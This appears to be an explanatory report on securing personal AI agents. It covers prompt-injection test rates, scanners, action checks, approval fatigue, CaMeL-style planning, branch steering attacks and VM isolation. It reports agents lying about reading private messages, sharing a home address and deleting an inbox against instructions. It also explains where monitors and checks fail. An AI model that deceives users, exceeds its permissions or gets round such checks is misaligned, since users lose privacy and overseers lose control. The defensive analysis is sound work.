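A system card is the document in which an AI company reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives these results:

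| Test | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards off | Injection safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, fixed attacks from public competitions (37 scenarios) | 1 to 15 | 0.1% chance of a success after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not part of the test |
| Browser, fixed attacks written against an older model (110 scenarios) | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |
| Clicking and typing on a computer screen, trained attacker (14 scenarios) | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
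| Coding, trained attacker (40 scenarios) | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker (40 scenarios) | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |

The scenario counts are the number of scenarios the attacker broke at least once. They matter more than the percentages if the attacker can keep trying. In the coding scenarios, 2% of attempts succeeded, and those attempts broke 18 of the 40 scenarios.

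The security firm Gray Swan built the test in the top row with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's successor to the US institute and several AI developers. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write injections against leading models, and kept 1,804 of the attacks that worked across many models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% when it worked through tools, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% when it operated a computer screen. An agent that answers the renter's email through a Gmail connector is working through tools, the safest of these settings, but it is more exposed when it uses a website's buttons and forms.

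The trained attacker in the lower rows is a Gray Swan program called Shade. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker would seldom know the exact situation in advance or get 200 tries. However, a determined attacker could train a program against Fable 5.1 itself, which Gray Swan did not do with Shade.

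The high coding rates come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's safety system passes requests that look like cyberattacks. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and obeyed none of the injections. This result is encouraging but probably slightly overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, since the safety system had already diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and these may have included the most effective ones.

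This also matters for other services that switch between models, such as dots, because a user's protection may depend on the weakest model that can receive a request. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On the computer-screen test, with safeguards off, Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 when the model reasoned before acting, and in 3.57% when it did not.

### What the rates say about Muse, dots and Spark

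Muse, dots and Gemini Spark don't run on Anthropic's models, so Fable 5.1's rates do not apply to them. The closest figure is for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark. That was the lowest rate for a model from outside Anthropic, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Spark launched with Gemini 3.5, so the 9.2% figure is only a rough guide to its rate.

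Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Some of the conditions put Claude at a disadvantage. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had theirs on. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because an attack written for one model tends to work best against that model.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots launched with, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison does not show how often attacks succeed.

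Even a reliable attack success rate for the model a product uses would not measure how often attacks succeed against the product itself. Muse and dots have action checks, so an injection that fools the model may still fail. A product can also be more vulnerable than its model, as with OpenClaw's mislabelled group messages.

A model can also improve against one route while getting worse against another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but regressed in one aspect of how it treats malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the regression involves text that users paste in. If the renter copies her landlord's email into the chat instead of letting the agent fetch it, the text presumably arrives under the user tag, and the model has less reason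 to distrust it.

Such figures also date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card for Fable 5.1's successor on 11 November.

### Training the model and scanning its input

Two defences account for most of these numbers. One is training the model itself. Developers give it tasks that contain planted instructions and reward it for finishing the user's task without following them. When they discover a new attack, they can add it to the training. According to ITPro, OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a new model trained this way after an internal team playing the attacker found weaknesses. It also set up what it calls a "rapid response loop" to find and fix further flaws.

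The other defence is a classifier, a separate program that scans what the agent is about to read and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic's version inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that classifiers can also examine the model's output and its internal activity.

A scanner is most useful when it catches attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's scanner cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, which was harder to fool even without the scanner, the rate fell only from 19% to 16%. This suggests that attacks subtle enough to fool a resistant model are often subtle enough to get past the scanner too. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the scanner's would therefore make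 the combination look safer than it is.

Anthropic got the 0% in the browser test with "auto mode", which checks the agent's actions as well as scanning its input, so the result can't be attributed to the scanner alone.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each defence, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had largely tested against fixed attacks or against attackers who did not adjust to the defence.

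Models have since improved a lot. *Prompt Injection Robustness* compares two Anthropic models from early 2026. In browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80% of scenarios and against the later Mythos Preview in one of 148. When the models operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. VentureBeat reported that an attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.6 in this setting reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

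In July, The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 of Anthropic's scenarios, and suggested that the problem might be solved for browser agents. In Anthropic's September browser test, which used a different set of attacks, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards and none did with auto mode on. The attack success rate against Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark also rose, from 2.0% after 15 attempts to 4.8%, probably because the September version was harder, with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

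Coding is the clearest example of a perfect score that didn't last. In February, VentureBeat reported that an attacker had failed against Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Seven months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, even with the scanner on. The scenarios may have differed, and the attacker had improved. Opus 5 is unlikely to have simply been a worse model, since Anthropic had reported large gains in its resistance to injection, including in coding. A 0% success rate means that a particular set of attacks failed, and the Frontier Model Forum sensibly advises companies not to rely on detection alone.

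### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of success each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 1,000 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it implies that any patient attacker would eventually succeed against even a very good model. Attempts in real tests are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times in one situation has probably found a hard one.

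Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. Fable 5.1's browser failures were also clustered, with all 29 in 10 of the 110 scenarios, while independent failures would have been spread over about 26.

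The table below uses invented figures to show how much this can matter. The average chance of success is 0.5% in every row.

| Who is vulnerable | 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen user | One attempt on each of 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a 0.5% chance per attempt | 99.3% chance of success | 5 victims on average |
| One user in 10, with a 5% chance per attempt | 10% | 5 victims on average |
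| One user in 100, with a 50% chance per attempt | 1% | 5 victims on average |

Clustering therefore protects most individuals from a persistent attacker, but it does not reduce the total damage from a mass mailing. An attacker who wants anyone's bank statements can expect five sets in each case. Mass mailing is the more worrying attack for a service with millions of users, because emailing them all costs almost nothing.

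Attempts are also not independent, because attackers learn from earlier ones. If they practise on their own agent, the first malicious email that reaches the renter's agent may be their thousandth attempt. Anthropic is right that most attackers do not know the target's exact set-up, but they can get a close copy of it from the hosted service. They still have to guess what is in the renter's mailbox and what she will ask her agent to do.

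Repeated attempts can also help the provider, because hundreds of similar injections, whether in one test account or in many users' mail, are easier to notice than one. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the provider blocks the text after the tenth, the other 990 fail. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the first ten succeeds is about 5%. Faster detection may therefore matter as much as a modest improvement in the model.

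### Attacks outside company tests

Independent researchers sometimes get much higher success rates than the system cards suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported on 1 September that a researcher had asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page and, in the most successful case, got it to run an attacker's code 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. Part of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about what counts as a failure, since a company's tests record only the outcomes their designers regard as breaches.

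There is less evidence of criminal attacks, and most of it, like October's fake invoices, concerns attempts rather than thefts. Google found a 32% rise over three months in malicious instructions planted on the web. At that rate, their number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

The number of victims depends on how often agents read planted instructions, as well as how often those instructions work. Muse has roughly 3 million weekly users. If one in 1,000 of their agents read an injection in a given week, and 0.5% of those injections worked, attackers would take over 15 agents a week (3,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.005). Both rates are invented, and the true result could easily be ten times higher or lower. Providers are best placed to measure the real rates because they can see what their agents read and do. Users often can't, since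 a theft like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on their devices, so a lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that there are none.

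## Permissions, approvals and limits on data flow

Some injections will fool any model, so providers also rely on a check to stop the resulting harmful actions. This helps only if an attacker who controls the model's output does not also control the check.

### One email through two action checks

Suppose Muse's model reads the altered lease and produces a call to email the landlord a reply with the renter's bank statements attached. The harness runs in a container and can't send it directly. Sheasha explains that every interaction with the outside world goes through Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Sentinel can therefore examine the request itself, including the recipient and attachments, instead of relying on the model's description of it.

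Sentinel then allows the request, blocks it or sends it to the renter for approval, according to Axios. Lower-risk tasks she has already authorised can go ahead, and she can limit that permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. If she has given no standing permission to email the landlord, she sees the draft and decides whether to send it.

The approval request should reach her without passing through the agent's model. If Sentinel relied on the model to ask her, a deceived model could write "Shall I send your reply about the lease?" and leave out the bank statements. It could also report a "yes" that she never gave. The check therefore has to build the request from the action itself, show it in the provider's app and receive her answer directly. Muse's apps connect straight to the user's VM, where Sentinel runs, so the request doesn't need to go through the model.

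Besides Sentinel, Muse has a separate set of models and classifiers, also outside the container, that checks the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for injections and other threats. Meta still expects some attacks to succeed, and it offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for an injection that affects one user. NebuSec's attack got data past Sentinel.

Dots combine a separate check with Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences for what a dot may do on its own. Suppose the renter's rule lets her dot draft replies but requires it to ask before sending them. If the rule were only a sentence in the model's input, the model could follow the hidden paragraph in the lease instead, perhaps because the paragraph claimed that she had already agreed. A check outside the model can apply the rule whatever the lease says. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026)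 reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, so the renter should have the final decision on this email in either service.

A dot can do less when it works without a request. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot uses read-only tools when it looks for ways to help in the background. A dot that found the altered lease this way could read the bank statements but would have no tool for emailing them. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it only after he approved it.

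Designers of an action check also have to decide how much of the agent's input to give it. A check that receives only "send this PDF to the landlord" may not have enough information to determine whether the renter asked for that. If it also reads the lease, a paragraph hidden there could mislead it too. In December 2025, Google described a "User Alignment Critic" for the agent in its Chrome browser. This second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and receives only information about the action, not the raw web page. This makes the critic harder to attack, but it may miss a fraud that only the page would reveal.

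A test of coding agents gives a rough idea of how much protection a check on an agent's actions can add. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. Against three Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, and none succeeded with it, so most of the protection there came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test did not cover dots.

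A permission check also has to run before anything else does. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, the program read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain a command. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's configuration.

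### Why people approve nearly everything

Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the company's usage data, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%.

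If 97% of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so these figures alone do not show that people are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

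| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a human and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. Requiring a human to approve everything therefore adds very little to a good automated check, at least in this setting.

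The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often the renter would catch the bank statements. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. She might also examine an email to her landlord more carefully than a programmer examines the fortieth command of the day, and an email is easier to understand than a command.

The change over time is probably more relevant to personal agents. Each trivial approval request makes the user less likely to notice an important one. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

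Users also find ways to avoid permission prompts, and asking too often can lead them to turn off all prompts. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

### Fewer prompts and weaker consent

Agents can interrupt users less often by letting them give permission in advance. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's approval card for a connected app may let the user allow an action once, allow future low-risk actions from the same account or, in some cases, always allow supported actions. Each broader option covers more actions that the user has not seen.

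Suppose the renter lets her agent send any reply to her landlord without asking her, because she knows him and writes to him often. This permission also covers the email with her bank statements, since that is a reply to him too. If an attacker has broken into his mailbox, the attacker gets the statements.

A permission to send replies without attachments would have spared her nearly as many questions and stopped this theft. A useful rule therefore limits what the agent may send as well as who may receive it. But the renter would have to think of attachments before anything had gone wrong. Few people will write careful rules for their own mailbox, so providers can help by choosing sensible defaults.

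Another way to reduce prompts is to limit the damage an agent's actions can do, so that more of them can run unsupervised. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default and let the agent write only inside the project's folder, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This approach is harder to apply to a personal agent because its main job is to read private mail and write to other people.

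A provider can also leave routine decisions to an automated check and save the user's attention for the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

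Automated checks still miss some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and auto mode initially missed 12% of them. The rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the check more context about the environment it was protecting. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure represents the miss rate in ordinary use.

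The user's attention may be most useful for larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users will have rejected a plan for its quality rather than its safety, but the higher rate suggests that people do read plans. The renter could probably judge "I will find the lease, check the city's cap and reply without attachments" more easily than six separate questions about searches and downloads.

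### When no one is attacking

Agents can exceed their permissions without an attacker's involvement. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc, was exchanging messages with his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to research it. Muse also pointed out a message from his editor about a deadline. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered explicitly declining it, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*. He also said that when he questioned Muse, it lied about what it had done.

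This is one user's account, and he may have misremembered a setting. Even so, a permission screen has failed if a technology columnist can use it and still misunderstand what he has allowed.

Meta employees have reported similar surprises. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts about Muse getting into encrypted personal messages and making up information about purchases. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), one employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but not from software that has access to a device where the user reads them.

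An action check that focuses on outgoing messages and purchases may not prevent this kind of breach, because the unwanted action is reading private data. A dot's background research carries the same risk, since read-only tools can't send or delete anything but can still bring a private message into the model's input.

In other cases, the user permits the task but leaves important details open. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the man's home address. The buyer drove for half an hour to collect the keyboard but left without it, because Muse had not told the seller that anyone was coming. Selling the keyboard required agreeing on a price and a meeting place, so the messages were within the task as Muse interpreted it. A check could have treated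 the home address as sensitive and required the seller's approval before Muse shared it.

When Meta launched the product, Sheasha warned that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but wrote that Meta expected its safety systems to make them less frequent and less damaging. The warning is fair about errors in general, but it does not explain how an agent could read messages that a user believed were off limits.

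Summer Yue's case shows most clearly why permission limits belong outside the model. Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was running. (Axios describes the loss as files on her Mac.)

Yue had used the same instructions on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent's input grew too long. The harness compacted it by replacing earlier text with a summary, which left out her instruction to ask first. She called trusting the agent with her real inbox a rookie mistake, but the software was also at fault.

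Yue ran the agent herself, so there was no provider to enforce her rule. Her only safeguard was a sentence in the model's input, which was lost during routine maintenance of that input. An action check that stored "ask before deleting" as a setting would have applied it to every deletion, regardless of what remained in the input. A hosted service could also offer a stop button that works from any device, which would have saved Yue from running to her computer.

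### The Agents Rule of Two

An action check has to judge each action correctly. Some designs instead limit what a deceived model could do, so that less depends on anyone's judgement. Meta published the simplest of them, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. It turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for designers and widens it beyond data theft. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

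- It processes content from people the user has no reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the provider needs some other reliable way to validate them. Alternatively, the agent can start a new session without the earlier content in its input.

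The renter's agent has all three properties when it answers the landlord. Under the rule, it could work alone only with one of them removed:

| Property removed | What the agent could still do for the renter | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changing things or communicating | Read the lease and draft a reply | The lease could make the draft misleading |
| Access to private data | Research the neighbourhood and post a question on a public forum | A web page could make it post something else |
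| Untrusted content | Send the landlord a document that she chose | The agent could pick the wrong document by mistake |

Willison liked the rule but disagreed that every pair is safe. An agent without private data can still do harm if it reads a stranger's instructions and can act on them, as the second row shows. The rule is therefore better for preventing data theft than for preventing harm in general.

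The rule also depends on what counts as a session. In the earlier payslips example, the agent could save the false address in a session where it has no permission to send, then use it in a later session that opens nothing from a stranger. Each session has only two of the properties, yet the payslips still go to the attacker. To apply the rule properly, a provider would also have to treat memories that came from strangers as untrusted content.

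Most of what people want from Muse, Spark and dots needs all three properties, so these products rely on the exception for supervised work. That supervision consists of the action check and the user's approval, both of which have weaknesses.

### Withdrawing autonomy after reading

A provider can also let the agent start with its full powers and remove some of them when it reads untrusted content. In a fresh session, the renter's agent could send her landlord a document without asking, but once it had opened the PDF, it would need her approval to send anything.

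*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes Fides, a system of this kind developed at Microsoft. Ordinary software labels everything the agent handles, recording whether the content is trusted and who may see it. When untrusted text enters the planning model's input, the whole input becomes untrusted. From then on, a policy can block any consequential action, whatever reasons the model gives for it.

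The wording of the attack is therefore irrelevant. Even if the hidden paragraph fully deceives the model, the restriction stays in place because the software doesn't use the model's output to decide whether to lift it.

If an agent needs approval for every action after it reads untrusted content, a personal agent will need approval almost immediately. When a user asks it to "check my email and deal with anything urgent," the first message it opens would make its input untrusted, and every later action would need approval. The agent would then produce so many prompts that people would stop reading them.

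Fides reduces this problem by keeping untrusted content out of the planning model's input when it can. It stores a tool's result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the planning model needs a fact from the result, it can have a separate model without tools extract it. If the planning model has to read the full text, the restriction applies.

Fides still relies on people to decide which sources are trusted and which actions are consequential, and a mistake in either decision leaves the system vulnerable. If the user's landlord is on the trusted list, for example, an attacker who takes over the landlord's email account is trusted too.

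### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing a system that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed the system, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). It extends Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read untrusted content.

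The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails, documents or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model, called the quarantined model, reads the text. This model can return an answer but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where every value came from.

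Suppose the renter asks her agent to check whether the rent increase in her landlord's new lease is within the city's cap, and to tell him the answer. The planner might write a program with these steps:

1. Find the latest email from the landlord's address in her contacts.
2. Extract the text of the attached lease.
3. Have the quarantined model return the old rent and the new rent as numbers.
4. Open the city's page and have the quarantined model return the cap as a percentage.
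5. Calculate whether the increase is within the cap.
6. Send the result to the landlord's address in her contacts.

The attack fails even if both models are easy to deceive. The hidden paragraph about bank statements reaches the quarantined model in step 3 and may well fool it, but that model can return only two numbers. It cannot search the mailbox or attach a file. The program has no step that fetches bank statements, and nothing in the lease can add one, because the planner finished the program before the system opened the lease.

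Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent every attack. Suppose the renter instead says, "Send my landlord the document he asks for in his email, at the address he gives there." The program now has to rely on the email for both the choice of document and the address. An attacker with access to the landlord's mailbox can ask for the renter's bank statements and supply a new address, and the program will send them there as planned.

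CaMeL handles this case by tracking data. Each value *v* carries a set of sources *S*(*v*) and a set of people who may read it, *R*(*v*). When the program combines two values *a* and *b*, the result has the sources of both and only the readers they share:

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*b*)

*R*(*a*, *b*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these sets against a security policy. An email policy might require either that the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message or that the renter supplied the address. Only the renter may read her bank statements, so *R* does not include the new address. *S* shows that the address came from the email. The message fails both conditions, so the interpreter blocks it or prompts her for approval.

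Its approval prompt can also be better than an ordinary one because the interpreter tracks where each value came from. The prompt could show her that the address came from the landlord's email and does not match her contacts. She is more likely to notice that than a wrong address in an otherwise normal-looking draft.

Anthropic describes how, in systems with several agents, one agent can read risky content and pass its findings to another, which may trust them more because they came from inside the system. Tenable's attack on ChatGPT exploited this kind of trust. CaMeL avoids the problem by tracking where data comes from, so a value that the quarantined model extracts from an email stays marked as coming from that email.

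### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without defences. This loss is modest, given that CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising an attack. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

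The loss would probably be greater for a personal agent. CaMeL works best when the planner can foresee the steps, but many useful requests are open-ended. If the renter says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the email has to determine the plan, which CaMeL prevents. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool, which would be a lot of work for ChatGPT, whose plugins connect to more than 4,000 apps.

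Even with CaMeL, the lease could make the quarantined model return the wrong rent, and the agent would then tell the landlord that an illegal increase was legal. CaMeL's guarantee does not cover such errors, because it applies to what the agent does and not to whether the text it produces is true. An approved reader can also be an impostor. If the renter asks her agent to send bank statements to the landlord's usual address, CaMeL will deliver them even if someone else controls his mailbox.

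Policies that refer doubtful cases to the user bring back approval fatigue. In the earlier example, the user asks the agent to pay a deposit into whatever account the landlord names. CaMeL would correctly identify the account number as coming from an email, but an honest landlord's number would come from an email too. A renter who has approved ten such payments may approve the eleventh without calling the landlord to check.

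Information can also escape through the program's behaviour. Suppose a program opens one web page if the renter's balance is above $3,000 and another if it is below. Whoever runs the site can learn which is true from the page opened, even though neither address contains the balance. CaMeL has a strict mode that applies the balance's restrictions to everything the program does as a result of checking it. This closes some of these leaks but also blocks more legitimate actions. An attacker may also learn something from how long a program takes or whether it stops with an error.

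CaMeL does not protect the user from the planner's mistakes. If Yue's planner had misunderstood her and written a program to delete old email, the interpreter would have run it unless a separate policy required approval. A poisoned memory added to the request could also influence the plan before CaMeL's protection begins.

### Planning for a screen the agent has not seen

CaMeL was designed for agents that call tools, but dots and Muse also use web browsers. In a browser, an agent usually looks at the screen, clicks something and looks again to decide what to do next, so every step of its plan seems to depend on untrusted content.

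*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Foerster and colleagues, offers a partial solution. Most websites follow predictable patterns, so a planner can write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the agent might find. If the renter wants to download a receipt from her landlord's payment site, the plan might be to sign in if a login form appears, close any cookie notice, and then open the list of payments. Another model identifies from the screen which situation applies, but it cannot add a branch to the plan.

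The design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. CaMeL lost much less on AgentDojo, though the benchmarks differ and 57% is the best result, not the average. A provider would struggle to sell an agent that failed at nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do.

The researchers also found a new attack, which they call branch steering. The attacker changes the page's appearance so that the agent follows a legitimate branch of its plan at the wrong moment. For instance, a page could disguise a payment confirmation button as the button that closes a cookie notice. The agent never leaves its plan, but one of the planned clicks now does something the renter did not want. Stopping this requires a check on what the click will actually do, such as having the payment service itself ask her to confirm the amount and recipient.

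## How users' virtual machines are kept apart, and how that fails

An action check limits what the renter's agent can do with her accounts, but it doesn't stop another customer's program from breaking out of its virtual machine and reading the files in hers. Her protection against that attack depends on how well the provider separates its users, because the attacker doesn't have to fool her agent or send her anything.

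### Three ways to separate users

The cheapest method is an access check in the application. All users share one program, database and machine, and the code adds a condition to each database query, such as "only rows that belong to this user". If a programmer omits the condition from one query, anyone who finds the gap can read other people's records without breaking into a computer. Moltbook exposed its whole database because it had not set such rules.

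Access checks are not enough for an agent that runs programs, because a program can open a file through the operating system instead of going through the service's queries. The provider therefore has to restrict the program itself.

Containers separate users' programs with features of the Linux kernel. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an engineer who works on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, describes two of them. Namespaces give a program a private view of files, network connections and other running programs, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. However, programs in every container send their requests, known as system calls, to the same kernel, so a flaw in how it handles a call from one container could expose the others.

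Google's gVisor adds a layer to this design by handling most system calls in its own program, so an attacker has to defeat gVisor and then find a way through to the real kernel.

Each VM has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over one VM's kernel controls only that VM. The users still share the hypervisor and the physical machine.

| Method | What users share | A single flaw that would expose another user |
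|---|---|---|
| Access checks in the application | The program, its database and the machine | One query without the check |
| Containers | The host computer's kernel | A kernel flaw that a program in a container can trigger |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the physical machine | A hypervisor flaw that allows a VM escape |

A service that runs users' agents in separate VMs still needs access checks. Muse's apps connect to the user's VM over the internet, so the service has to confirm that the person connecting owns that VM. If that check fails, someone could get into another user's VM even if the hypervisor isolates the VMs perfectly.

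### What the hypervisor does

On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is part of the host computer's kernel and uses the processor's virtualization features to run VMs. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates hardware such as a disk or a network card.

For most work, the processor runs the VM's code directly. It keeps that code in a restricted mode, in which even the VM's kernel cannot touch the memory of the host or of other VMs. The hypervisor steps in when the VM needs something from outside. When the renter's agent saves the lease, for example, the process is roughly this:

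1. The program asks the VM's own kernel to save the file.
2. That kernel works out which parts of the disk to write, and sends the request to what appears to be a disk.
3. The disk is imaginary, so the processor pauses the VM and returns control to KVM.
4. The monitor writes the data to a file on the physical machine that stands in for the VM's disk.
5. The VM resumes.

VM escapes usually start at steps 3 and 4, where software on the host processes what the VM sent. For example, if the VM gives a false length for a request and the imitation disk doesn't check it, the disk might write data outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker who controls that data may be able to run code on the host.

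Providers can make such flaws rarer by using a monitor that does less. Bhardwaj says that QEMU, an older monitor that imitates many kinds of hardware, has historically been a target for escapes. Newer monitors such as Amazon's Firecracker imitate only a few devices and are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A VM run by such a monitor is called a microVM. A provider can also confine each imitated device separately, so that an attacker who takes over the disk does not also control the network card.

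These VMs are slower than containers at some tasks, and the host can't easily reclaim memory it has allocated to them. Bhardwaj thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting, because engineers can often fix a slow system but a company may never recover its users' trust after a breach. He also says escapes remain possible through KVM or the devices. Firecracker relies on KVM, so a smaller monitor does not protect against a flaw in KVM.

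### Inside a Muse virtual machine

Inside each user's VM, Meta runs the agent in a container and keeps the security services, including Sentinel and the credential service, outside it. Sheasha calls the container the runtime cell.

Meta made the cell with systemd-nspawn, a standard Linux tool, and restricted it in five ways:

| Restriction on the cell | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
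| Remapped root user | Root, the Linux administrator account, counts as an ordinary user outside the cell | An intruder with root in the cell cannot use it to shut down the security services or read their files |
| Separate file system | The cell has its own complete copy of Debian Linux | A program cannot simply open the more sensitive files stored elsewhere on the VM |
| Filtered system calls | The kernel refuses certain requests, including io_uring, a fast way to read and write data | An attacker cannot use flaws in the kernel code behind those requests |
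| No right to inspect other processes | The kernel withholds a privilege called CAP_SYS_PTRACE | A program cannot use that privilege to copy secrets from another program's memory |
| No right to administer the network | The cell gets a virtual network connection but not the privilege CAP_NET_ADMIN | A program cannot rewrite network settings to send traffic around Sentinel |

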